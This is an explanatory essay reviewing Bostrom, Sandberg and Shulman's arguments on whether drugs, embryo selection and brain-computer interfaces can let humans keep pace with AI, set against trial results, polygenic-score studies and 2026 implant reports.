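# Nick Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute colleagues on whether biological enhancement can keep pace with AI

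## What Bostrom, Sandberg and Shulman claimed, and what ordinary enhancement can do

Cognitive enhancement means improving core mental capacities, such as memory, attention or reasoning, beyond repairing a specific defect. People have pursued it for thousands of years through schooling, memory training and stimulants. Between 2009 and 2014, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman examined how much further drugs, genetic selection and brain implants might take it. Bostrom also asked whether people enhanced in these ways could keep pace with computers.

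Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's prospects. It opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who holds a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was a senior research fellow there. Shulman worked with Bostrom on genetic enhancement.

Of the three men, only Bostrom compared biological enhancement with machines, in chapter 2 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in an essay for The Conversation the same year. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg reviewed the available methods, the ethical objections to them and the rules governing them, but did not forecast a race with AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated what embryo selection could do over some fifty years. Clinics would test the DNA of several IVF embryos and implant the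 one with the best prediction for a trait.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He concluded that biological enhancement, especially through genetic selection, could probably achieve at least a weak form of it. But he expected progress to be slow, and he thought the ultimate limits of machine intelligence were so far above those of any biological brain that enhancement would not let people keep up.

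### What an IQ score measures

Much of the argument uses IQ points. Test makers scale IQ so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and a little over 2% score above 130. A score gives a person's position relative to other people. The scale has no natural zero, so someone who scores 120 is not 20% more intelligent than someone who scores 100.

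Bostrom and Sandberg called IQ an imperfect estimate of general cognitive capacity, but said that people with higher scores tend to have better health and fewer social and economic misfortunes. They cited Salkever's estimate that one additional IQ point is associated with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. They found no corresponding link with happiness.

IQ scores can also rise without a matching rise in general ability. In most western countries, average scores rose by about 2.5 points per decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Bostrom and Sandberg attribute it mostly to a change in which specific mental skills people develop, perhaps because schools and modern life demand more abstract and visual reasoning. An enhancement treatment may likewise raise test scores more than it raises general ability.

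### The 2009 definition

Bostrom and Sandberg defined cognition as the processes an organism uses to organise information: perceiving it, selecting it through attention, representing it, retaining it and using it to guide behaviour. An intervention on any of these is therapy if it corrects a specific pathology, and enhancement if it improves the function in some other way, regardless of how well the person ends up performing. A drug that helps someone with a naturally poor memory is therefore an enhancement, though that person may still remember less than a patient with early Alzheimer's disease whose memory was good to begin with. They suspected that the distinction had little practical significance, and did not keep to it strictly.

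Their definition also includes external aids, from pen and paper to search engines. They said that computing and information technology had produced the most dramatic advances so far in the ability to process information, and that hardware and software already gave people effective abilities well beyond those of an unaided brain. In 2009, though, they treated computers as tools for people. Machines could take over storage and retrieval, while people kept the work of linking data into concepts and skilled judgement, which "cannot so far be outsourced to computers to the same extent".

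### Small broad gains and large narrow ones

Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that, as a rule of thumb, biomedical methods improve performance on typical test tasks by about 10–20%. Someone who could recall ten words from a list would recall eleven or twelve. Mental techniques can produce gains of 1,000% or more, but only in narrow domains such as memorising particular kinds of material.

The classic memory technique is the method of loci. The learner imagines walking through a building, leaves a vivid object in each room to stand for an item on the list, and later retraces the route to recall them. Researchers who compared contestants in the World Memory Championships with ordinary people found no systematic differences in brain anatomy, but the contestants made heavier use of regions that serve spatial navigation, and nearly all of them reported using this method. The method works best on meaningless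 material such as strings of digits, and it does not seem to help with complex everyday activities. A drug that acts on working memory, by contrast, might slightly improve performance on every task that requires it. Bostrom and Sandberg thought small biomedical gains were worth having because they would apply this broadly.

*Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009), a companion paper written with the philosopher Rebecca Roache, listed several reasons why the gains might not carry over from the laboratory to everyday life. A drug could improve the tested task while subtly worsening others that nobody measured. Its benefit could fade with long use. It could also sharpen one capacity without improving grades or productivity. Stimulants can have a hidden drawback, because a person who stays awake on them loses the sleep in which the brain consolidates memories. By 2014 Bostrom had become more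 doubtful. In an endnote to *Superintelligence* he called it "generally dubious" whether the reported 10–20% gains were real, lasting and useful in practice.

Nutrition and public health look better, mainly for people who lack something. Severe iodine deficiency in early life lowers IQ by an average of about 12.5 points, according to research that Bostrom cites, and fortified salt prevents it for a few cents per person per year. A commenter on *SRG 4*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, put the average gain from iodine programmes lower, at 3 or 4 points. Removing lead, eradicating parasites and ensuring adequate sleep are similar measures. Bostrom ruled out such measures as a way to superintelligence, but he expected them to help the deprived and widen the world's pool of talent, with only modest gains for populations that already eat and study well.

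### Why Bostrom doubted that a pill could do much more

Bostrom gave two reasons for thinking it implausible that some chemical could sharply raise the intelligence of a healthy person. One is that the brain's performance depends on the delicate coordination of many factors, especially during critical stages of embryonic development. Such a self-organising structure needs careful tuning, and adding one substance to a finished brain is unlikely to provide that.

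The other reason is that natural selection would probably have already produced any easy improvement to the brain. Bostrom allowed an exception for changes whose drawbacks would have been too great for our ancestors, such as a larger head at birth, which makes delivery more dangerous, or a brain that burns more glucose. He thought the most promising drugs would exploit such differences between ancestral and modern conditions.

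The animal research in the 2009 review fits the view that the brain is full of trade-offs. Mice modified to produce more of one receptor subunit in the brain learned faster and remembered longer, but they also became more sensitive to certain kinds of pain. This doesn't prove that a powerful drug is impossible, but it is a reason to expect small effects, and there are now enough trials of existing drugs to test that expectation.

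### What trials of drugs and creatine have found

These trials usually report a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the treated and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.1 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That would equal 1.5 IQ points if the effect applied to IQ itself, which these trials have not established.

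That is the figure for modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, a meta-analysis of people who were not sleep-deprived, found an overall effect of 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.15. The effect did not differ significantly between mental functions, or between doses of 100 and 200 milligrams. Scientific American's *A Safe Drug to Boost Brainpower* had described modafinil as the only chemical to have passed rigorous tests. The two assessments are compatible, since an effect can be statistically solid but too small for most users to notice.

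Modafinil does more for exhausted people. According to *Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review, a 400-milligram dose significantly reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours without sleep. However, repeated doses may fail to prevent deterioration over longer periods and can leave people overconfident about their abilities. Here the drug makes up for a shortfall, much as iodine does. Bostrom and Sandberg had already noticed that several drugs helped low performers most, and suggested that this might be a general pattern.

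Early estimates of the benefit from methylphenidate, the attention-deficit drug sold as Ritalin, were much larger. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of drugs and their alternatives, includes a large positive effect of 1.4 from an earlier meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues, but concludes overall that drugs are no more effective than computer training, exercise and sleep. Larger samples have since produced lower estimates. Together, 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants in all, suggest modest benefits, and there are signs that journals published favourable results on memory more readily than unfavourable ones.

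More recent experiments have also found little or no benefit. Setionago (2025), in *Study*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, described a trial in which a low dose of methylphenidate improved healthy adults' accuracy on some memory tasks but left their overall cognitive function unchanged. Among healthy users, people worry most about students, and *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* collects estimates that 4–8% of them take such stimulants. Its experiment found no improvement in exam performance.

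One trial suggests why users might believe in the drugs anyway. MDedge's *Cognition-boosting ‘smart drugs’ not so smart for healthy people* (2022) reported that researchers gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo and set them a complex problem-solving task. On the drugs, participants spent more time on each problem and made more moves, more quickly, but their overall performance did not significantly improve. Users may find it difficult to tell working harder from working better. With 40 participants, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, but probably not a dramatic one.

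Creatine comes close to Bostrom's evolutionary exception. It is a nutrient that makes more energy available to cells, including brain cells. Bostrom and Sandberg wrote in 2009 that it appeared to benefit overall cognitive performance. According to the guide in *SRG 4*, Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, would not have been surprised if it raised normal people's IQ by 3 points.

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults*, pooled 16 randomised trials of creatine with 492 participants. Memory improved by 0.31 standard deviations, and attention time and processing speed also improved. Creatine had no significant effect on overall cognition or on executive function, the planning and control of thought. *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, a 2026 review that relays these results, adds that the evidence was of moderate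 quality for memory and low quality for everything else, and that people with existing health conditions were among those who benefited most. So the memory effect may be real, and it is larger than modafinil's, but the trials did not show the general improvement that Bostrom and Sandberg hoped for. Since some participants were patients, the memory figure may overstate the benefit to a healthy person.

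Bostrom's scepticism about drugs has therefore held up well, at least for the substances people take. The trials are weaker evidence about drugs that nobody has developed. According to the 2009 review, every medicine then on the market with some enhancing effect had started as a treatment for a disease, and its effect on healthy people was a lucky accident.

### The case for changing the rules

Bostrom and Sandberg blamed this partly on regulation. Agencies license medicines to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, so a company with a drug that only improves the thinking of healthy people would struggle to get approval. They argued that this creates perverse pressure to classify more of the normal human range as illness so that people can get drugs that might help them concentrate. They argued that it also makes access unequal, because healthy users have to find an open-minded doctor, and well-connected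 people are better at that.

In food law, by contrast, a manufacturer did not need to name a disease when it asked the European Food Safety Authority to assess a claim that creatine improves cognition. *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) records that the authority's panel accepted better cognitive function as a beneficial physiological effect in its own right. The manufacturer still had to supply evidence that the product works.

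Bostrom and Sandberg suggested two possible ways to regulate enhancement drugs. Regulators could permit any enhancement no riskier than activities society already tolerates, such as smoking, mountain climbing or horse riding, with suitable warnings. Or they could license people who show they understand the risks, although a demanding test would exclude people of low cognitive ability, who may have the most to gain. Bostrom and Sandberg also thought the case for a right to enhance oneself without interference was very strong, and the case for public subsidy more debatable.

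They also wanted large-scale public funding, since governments paid for research on teaching methods and information technology but not on enhancement drugs. They argued that even a slight upward shift in the whole distribution of ability would substantially reduce learning problems and might have important effects on technology and the economy through people at the top. This reasoning is sound if somebody finds a treatment with general and lasting effects. The trials since then give little reason to expect one from modafinil or methylphenidate. Those results strengthen the case for the field studies the authors also requested, which would follow users and judge an enhancer by how well they do in everyday life.

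They singled out infant formula as a priority. In one trial, children whose mothers took fatty-acid supplements later did better on cognitive tests. This and other evidence on nutrition before and shortly after birth suggested to them that the right nutrients might have a lifelong effect at low cost. They called for research to find the best composition, and then for regulation to make manufacturers adopt it. The proposal also fits Bostrom's later view that the brain can be improved far more during early development than in adulthood. In the book, he moves quickly from drugs to embryos for much the same reason.

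## How much intelligence embryo selection could add

In embryo selection, a clinic chooses among a couple's embryos, which differ genetically as siblings do, without altering their genes. To rank the embryos, it takes a few cells from each and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Shulman and Bostrom asked how much more intelligent the resulting child would be, on average, than a child from an embryo picked at random.

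### The calculation

How much embryo selection could add depends partly on how much siblings differ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If common genetic variants with additive effects (effects that sum) account for half of this variance, they contribute 112.5. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so about half of the additive variance, or 56.25, lies between children of the same parents. The square root of 56.25 is 7.5, the number of points Shulman and Bostrom used as the standard deviation of siblings' genetic potential. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces parts of their paper, calls this conservative because the usual range is 7 to 11 points.

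The other part is how far the best of several random draws tends to lie above the average. Multiplying that distance by 7.5 gives the gains in Shulman and Bostrom's table:

| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only 7.3 points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds 5.5. Very high scores are rare, so each new embryo is less likely to score higher than the best one so far. The eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of doing so, and the hundred-and-first has a 1 in 101 chance. When a late embryo does score higher, the margin is usually very small.

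These gains also assume that scientists know the effect of every common additive variant. Real scores are much less accurate. Geneticists measure accuracy by R², the share of the population's variance that a score explains. If the score is as accurate among siblings as it is in the population, the gain is roughly:

gain ≈ (expected best of *n*) × 15 × √(R²/2)

For ten embryos, this gives 11.5 points at an R² of 0.5, 9.4 points at 0.33 and 5.2 points at 0.10. The gain grows with the square root of R², so a score that explains a fifth as much variance gives 45% of the gain. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern took 33% as the share of variance that common variants could explain on the intelligence tests then in use, and also got a ceiling of about 9 points for ten embryos.

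Ten embryos is optimistic, though, because a typical IVF cycle yields about five viable ones, which lowers the gain at an R² of 0.5 to 8.7 points. The best embryo may also fail to survive freezing, to implant or to reach birth, leaving the couple with the second or third best. When Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients, the feasible gain from the best score of 2016 was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Without such losses, using the same score to choose among ten embryos would have gained about 3 points.

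### The case that the gains are small

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, checked this kind of modelling against data. They took the genomes and cognitive test results of 919 young Greek men, paired the genomes at random to make 500 virtual couples, and simulated ten embryos for each couple by reshuffling the parents' chromosomes in a realistic way. Their polygenic score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The top embryo of ten was predicted to score about 3 points above the average, and the top embryo of five about 2.5 points above. Among couples with ten embryos, the predicted gain ranged from 1 to 7 points.

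The formula gives 3.4 points for ten embryos at that accuracy, so the simulation broadly confirms it. Karavani and colleagues were pessimistic because the scores available in 2019 were weak. They expected scores to improve and calculated that one explaining four times as much variance would double the gain to about 6 points.

They also stressed how uncertain the result is for any one child. With a score that explained 30% of the variance and ten embryos to choose from, 95% of the selected children would have IQs between 84 and 134, compared with 70 to 130 without selection. About a quarter of the selected children would still score below the population average.

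To check this in real people, they looked at height in 28 large families with almost ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the families, and in 5 that child was shorter than the family average. The average gain, though, was close to the theoretical prediction. The variation between families matters a good deal for a couple paying for the service, but less for Bostrom's argument, which is about the average effect when many people use the technique.

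The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that better scores will not help much. A large study of siblings found that common variants explain about 14% of the variance in IQ within families. Gusev treats this as a limit that no score of the usual kind can exceed, however many people researchers study. In a simulation of 100,000 families, selecting from ten embryos gained about 6 IQ points with a score at that limit and about 3.5 with the score then available. Gusev points out that a person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. That comparison understates the gain's importance, because test errors cancel out over many people and a real difference in ability does not.

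Selection for one trait can also shift others. According to Gusev, the variants that raise IQ overlap slightly with those that raise the risk of autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and anorexia (0.06). Parents who try to avoid such effects by selecting on several traits at once will gain less on each.

### Newer scores

A score can look more accurate than it is. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that some early scores partly picked up the social advantages of well-off families and ethnic groups. Siblings share those advantages, so this part of the prediction doesn't help parents choose between embryos. The remedy is to check whether the sibling with the higher score also does better.

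Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, has run this check on its own score. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* gives the results for volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score explained 16.4% of the variance on a short reasoning test, several times as much as the score available to Karavani and colleagues. Across the sample, a person one standard deviation higher on the polygenic score did 0.406 standard deviations better on the test, on average. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings the figure was 0.355, so the score kept most of its predictive power within families. Results were similar in a sample of 736 American sibling pairs aged 9 and 10.

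The British test takes only a few minutes, so its scores are noisy, which makes any predictor look weaker. After correcting for this in both samples, Herasight's researchers estimated the association with general ability among siblings at 0.448. Putting these figures in the formula in place of the square root of R² converts them to IQ points. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then add about 5.8 points using the uncorrected British figure and 7.3 using the corrected one. With five embryos, the gains would be about 4.4 and 5.5 points.

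The uncorrected result is almost exactly Gusev's ceiling of 6 points, so the company and its critic are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The correction accounts for most of the difference between them. It's reasonable in principle, since parents would be selecting for ability rather than performance on one brief test, but it assumes that the test's errors are random and that the test measures general ability. Rarer variants, which Gusev's limit leaves out, could raise the gains further.

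The score has had little independent checking. Herasight keeps its details secret for commercial reasons, and one of the three reviewers of the published paper strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed them. The researchers report that their main findings also hold for a score built from public data. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the paper's abstract. The effect of the score was only 66% as large in African Americans, and the researchers found no substantial harmful effects on other traits. The blogger expects such results to hold up but did not test them.

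Researchers who studied polygenic scores for breast cancer in families and embryos were more cautious. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* advises against polygenic screening as a routine way to choose embryos, partly because scores work less well among relatives and nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health. The paper does not directly address intelligence. Selection for intelligence can't be tested directly until children whose parents selected for it are old enough to take IQ tests.

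For now, a couple with five to ten good embryos might expect to gain 4 to 7 IQ points, before the losses that Gwern modelled. This is well short of 11.5 points, a figure that assumes complete genetic knowledge. In the abstract of *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They expected very large changes only if scientists could also make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

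### Iterated embryo selection

With such stem cell-derived gametes, a laboratory could breed several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom describe four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Cross the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
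4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

Repeating selection over several rounds largely avoids the diminishing returns of a single round. One couple's embryos can contain only the variants the couple carries, and even a thousand embryos will not include a nearly ideal combination. Crossing selected embryos from different families brings together more favourable variants than any one couple has, so the next round starts with a higher average and new variation.

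Shulman and Bostrom's table gives a gain of less than 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing 1 embryo in 10, and less than 130 after ten. These are upper bounds because selection gradually uses up the genetic variation it works on. Once every embryo carries the favourable variant at some point in the genome, selection can't add anything more there.

The method also has drawbacks for families. If only a few people supply the starting cells, later embryos inherit the same harmful recessive variants from both sides. To avoid this, a laboratory would need many donors, or would have to use part of its selection to remove those variants instead of raising intelligence. With many donors, the final child would have a much weaker genetic tie to the people who raise it, and would be more closely related to other children from the same programme. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could reduce demand.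 However, a laboratory could spread the fixed cost over many children.

The idea of iterated embryo selection began in animal breeding, where the geneticists Chris Haley and Peter Visscher described a version in 1998. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the current form, in 2009. The philosopher Robert Sparrow later called it "in vitro eugenics". In the abstract posted in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, Sparrow suggests scientists might also use the process to study the heredity of genetic disorders.

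### Stem cell-derived gametes in 2026

Nobody can yet carry out the second step in humans, but it works in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi, a Japanese developmental geneticist, turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups.

The Californian company Conception, which collaborates with Hayashi, announced in June 2026 that it had made early human egg cells. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how its researchers turned blood cells into stem cells, then grew these into miniature ovaries containing the eggs. Some of the cells have begun meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, but the company still has to grow them to maturity. Its claim to be first is questionable because an earlier review, *Mammalian in vitro gametogenesis*, reported that human stem cells could develop into early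 egg cells.

Sperm are at a similar stage. In a University of Pennsylvania experiment described in EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, researchers combined human stem cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice, where the stem cells formed the precursors of sperm. Some began meiosis, but none matured fully. Commercial interest seems premature given the state of the science. Delange's *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (November 2026) discusses claims that human sperm can now develop in the laboratory, and the scientific and safety problems that remain.

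A team in Oregon has got further by another route. Neergaard (2025) reported in *Researchers turn human skin cells into eggs* that it replaced the nucleus of a human egg with one from a skin cell and produced eggs that sperm could fertilise. The resulting chromosomes were abnormal, and the team thought trials in people might be a decade away. In Live Science's *Scientists created human egg cells from skin cells*, Hayashi called the technique currently too inefficient and risky for clinical use. The technique also uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would not provide the large supply that iterated selection requires.

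Hayashi is more hopeful about stem cells, and predicted in The Guardian's *Quest to create viable human sex cells in lab progressing rapidly* that his laboratory was about seven years from making viable human eggs or sperm. Iterated selection would also require laboratories to make both eggs and sperm from embryos, quickly and repeatedly, without errors building up between rounds.

An easier first use would be to make a hundred or more eggs for one couple and select once. The child would be fully related to both parents. If the score were as accurate as Herasight's corrected figure, choosing the best of a hundred embryos would add about 12 points. Gwern notes that the clinic would still have to test each embryo, so costs would rise steadily with the number of embryos while each extra one added less benefit.

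Bostrom also considered genome synthesis, which means writing DNA from scratch. Everyone carries many rare mutations, and those that have any effect are mostly slightly harmful. A laboratory could build a "spell-checked" version of an embryo's genome with those mutations corrected. Unlike selection, this could introduce variants that neither parent has. Gwern estimated that synthesising a full human genome would cost about $1 billion and thought the method was probably decades away.

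### Can the gains run far beyond anyone alive?

Bostrom thought these techniques, once fully developed, might produce people who are on average more intelligent than anyone who has yet lived. That depends on whether genetic effects measured in ordinary people still add up far outside the normal range. A gain of 130 points, or 8.7 standard deviations, from the average of 100 would give an IQ of 230. Only about one person in 30,000 scores above 160, and a score of 230 has no clear meaning because IQ ranks people against each other.

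The sums may hold for a while. Additive models predict well within the range that researchers can observe, and breeders have taken many traits in crops and livestock far beyond anything in the founding population. Gusev objects that breeders can control the environment and select sires from very large populations. Iterated selection might partly reproduce the advantage of large populations, but control over the environment is harder to match.

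Two technical problems would grow with every round. Most of the variants in a polygenic score do not affect the brain themselves but sit near variants that do. Repeated crossing separates the two, so the score would become less accurate unless researchers kept testing it on people born from the process. Small side effects would also build up. If Gusev's correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism held throughout, one round that gained 11.5 points would raise the genetic risk of autism by about 0.2 standard deviations, and a gain of 130 points would raise it by about 2.6. Herasight's researchers found no such harm in their data, but they studied the ordinary range of scores.

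Gwern finds iterated selection one of the scariest of these techniques and the hardest to evaluate, and says the effects of moving many standard deviations are unclear. If the gametes work, a gain of two or three standard deviations is a fairly modest extrapolation, because it would produce people comparable to the most able now living. Beyond that, the data cannot show how much further intelligence would rise or what else would change, so the bound of 130 points is a poor guide to what ten rounds would achieve.

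## Whether brain-computer interfaces offer a faster route

A brain-computer interface carries signals directly between a brain and a computer. Some devices use electrodes to record the activity of neurons, and software translates the pattern into a cursor movement or a word. Others send signals into the brain by stimulating neurons, as an implant for artificial vision does. Implants are the natural reply to Bostrom's claim that biological enhancement is too slow, because a surgeon can fit either kind in an adult, while an enhanced child would take two decades to grow up.

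### Musk's argument from bandwidth

The best-known advocate of this route is Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He made the argument in an August 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Phones and laptops, he said, already act as an extra layer of the mind, so "you're actually already a cyborg", but the connection to them is slow. He estimated that the average person sends less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. An AI could send terabits per second. Musk said that even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence, and would find it "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years.

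Elon Musk fears what could happen to humans if AI becomes much more intelligent than they are. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he points out that humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and says that Neuralink's long-term aspiration is "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reports that he has since promised to increase production of the company's brain implants, partly so that people can keep pace with superintelligent AI.

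Musk's arithmetic is loose, because a word in running English carries perhaps 5 to 10 bits, but his estimate is the right order of magnitude. Someone who speaks a fairly typical 16,000 words a day averages one or two bits per second. While talking, at about 150 words per minute, the same person sends 12 to 25 bits per second. The average is low mainly because people spend most of the day neither talking nor typing, and a faster channel would not help during the hours when they have nothing to send.

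### What implants had restored by late 2026

The most impressive results are in speech. Casey Harrell lost the ability to talk because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Cassella (2026), in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*, describes him as almost completely unable to move. An implant from the academic BrainGate trial now translates his attempts to speak into synthesised words. He can talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

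Two companies announced similar results in September 2026. Paradromics said the first person to receive its Connexus implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. Neuralink showed a man with ALS who communicates by thinking words. He is the third participant in its speech trial (Quintet, 2026, *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*). The device speaks in the voice he had before his illness, but Neuralink had not yet published peer-reviewed data (Myle, *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*).

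In *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, Moran (2026) describes the speeds as approaching natural conversation, which is generous. Harrell's research team has put his average at about 56 words per minute. One of the fastest published decoders reached 78 in 2023 for a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke, but it got about a quarter of the words wrong. The table shows how long each channel would take to convey a 3,000-word explanation.

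| Channel | Words per minute | Minutes for 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typing | 40 | 75 |
| Harrell's implant | 56 | 54 |
| Fast decoder of 2023 | 78 | 38 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 20 |

If engineers doubled the speed of the 2023 decoder, it would roughly match speech. That would save Harrell 34 minutes on each such explanation. A healthy person, who can already speak that fast, would save nothing. The explanation would be no better in either case, because these devices restore output, and the thinking takes place before the implant picks up anything.

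No known trial has used an implant to raise a healthy person's reasoning or memory. The studies listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are for people with quadriplegia, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment. The closest result comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory. In 2018 an American team recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the same region with similar patterns while the patients memorised images. Their recall improved by about 35% over their own baseline. Musk's programme would eventually need this kind of result, because the stimulation changed a mental process and not just its output. But epilepsy of this type often damages memory, so the device may have made up for a deficit, as the stimulant drugs seem to do in tired people.

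Fortune (2024) reported that Musk also expected someone with a Neuralink implant to outperform a professional video gamer within a year or two, thanks to faster reactions. Even if that happened, it would only mean that the implant had shortened the time between intention and action.

### Surgery for people who are not ill

Bostrom's first objection in *Superintelligence* is that brain implants carry medical risks. Electrodes can cause infection or bleeding or shift out of place, and cognitive decline may follow. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Someone with a severe disability might reasonably accept such risks, but Bostrom argues that healthy volunteers would want a very substantial enhancement in return.

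The Parkinson's study is weak evidence about the devices Musk has in mind, because its electrodes stimulated structures deep in the brain, in people with a degenerative disease, whereas speech decoders record from near the surface. Displacement has been a real problem, though. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, most of the implant's fine threads pulled back from the brain tissue, and Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that only about 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working. He said the second patient's implant had about 400 electrodes providing signals. Another company, Synchron, avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a blood vessel. Its trial of six patients recorded no death or lasting disability from the device within a year, but the signals are cruder, and patients use them for simple computer control rather than speech.

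Musk largely accepts Bostrom's point about who should go first. He wants to begin with patients, because they have the most to gain and no device is free of risk. He would consider healthy people once thousands of users have had implants for years with minimal harm. He also hopes to give some patients a faster data rate than healthy people have: "While we're in there, why not?" Starting with patients is sensible, but the years of waiting use up part of the time that an adult implant was supposed to save.

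Even if surgery were safe, implants would be hard to upgrade, a problem Sandberg raised in *Q&A*, an IEEE Spectrum interview about neurotechnology. Unlike buying a better phone at a shop, getting a better implant means going to hospital to have the old one taken out. Because the hardware improves every year, early adopters would soon have obsolete implants.

### What a healthy person would gain over a screen

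Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant by using their eyes, ears and hands to operate an external computer, with far less risk, expense and inconvenience. He and Sandberg had already said much the same in 2009. They noted that the digital part of a medical implant could in principle connect to any software, including the internet. They also described a demonstration in which a healthy volunteer with an implant in the nerves of the arm controlled a robotic arm, received touch feedback from it, and exchanged simple signals with another person's implant. But they concluded that people without disabilities could probably do essentially the same things "more cheaply, safely, and effectively through eye, finger, and voice control".

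A researcher interviewed for the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* takes the same view of an implant for searching the world, saying it would be easier to tell a computer what to look for. This argument has grown stronger since 2014 because people can now ask a computer for things in ordinary speech.

Several members of the online reading group in *SRG 4* thought Bostrom underestimated the value of convenience. One said that searching the web on a phone had been a real improvement on searching at a desk, and that an implant might be a similar improvement. Another wanted an implanted notepad and spreadsheet to remember names and where the car was parked. A sceptic replied that each of these jobs takes perhaps 30 seconds a day with existing tools, and that better spreadsheets would be more useful than a direct connection to the present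 ones. Another participant pointed out that someone who gets lost in a long chain of logic would still get lost with a spreadsheet wired to the brain, because their working memory would be no larger.

The sceptics have the stronger case as far as existing software goes. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, Sandberg judges an implant by whether it offers something people badly want and can't get any other way. He suggested a device that controls body weight, which has nothing to do with intelligence.

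### Whether the brain could use more data

Bostrom next objects to the central point of Musk's case. The human retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex, a large part of the brain, is specialised for extracting meaning from that data. Sending the brain more data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at making sense of it. Almost the whole brain is involved in that work, so a person would need a prosthesis for all of it. Such a device would itself be a human-level AI, and Bostrom sees no reason to put it in a skull, since "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone".

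One reply in the reading group was that this only concerns input. People convey information by typing and speaking at a tiny fraction of the rate at which they take it in by sight, so an implant could improve output most. This is true, and the trials support it, since nearly all their successes involve reading signals out of the brain. Sandberg also considers reading out much easier than writing in, but he adds that communication usually runs both ways, and that perfect read-out with poor write-in would leave people "somewhat stuck". A person who could instruct an AI a hundred times faster would still have to decide what to ask for and understand the response.

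The group's organiser asked why people assume that making sense of data is the bottleneck, and whether, if it is, data in a different form might be easier to digest. Another participant found both faster reading and faster typing useful, which suggests that comprehension has some spare capacity. Musk said that he listens to recordings at one and a half or two times normal speed, which suggests the same. But that is at most a doubling, and it doesn't require an implant. Musk's megabit would be tens of thousands of times faster than speech.

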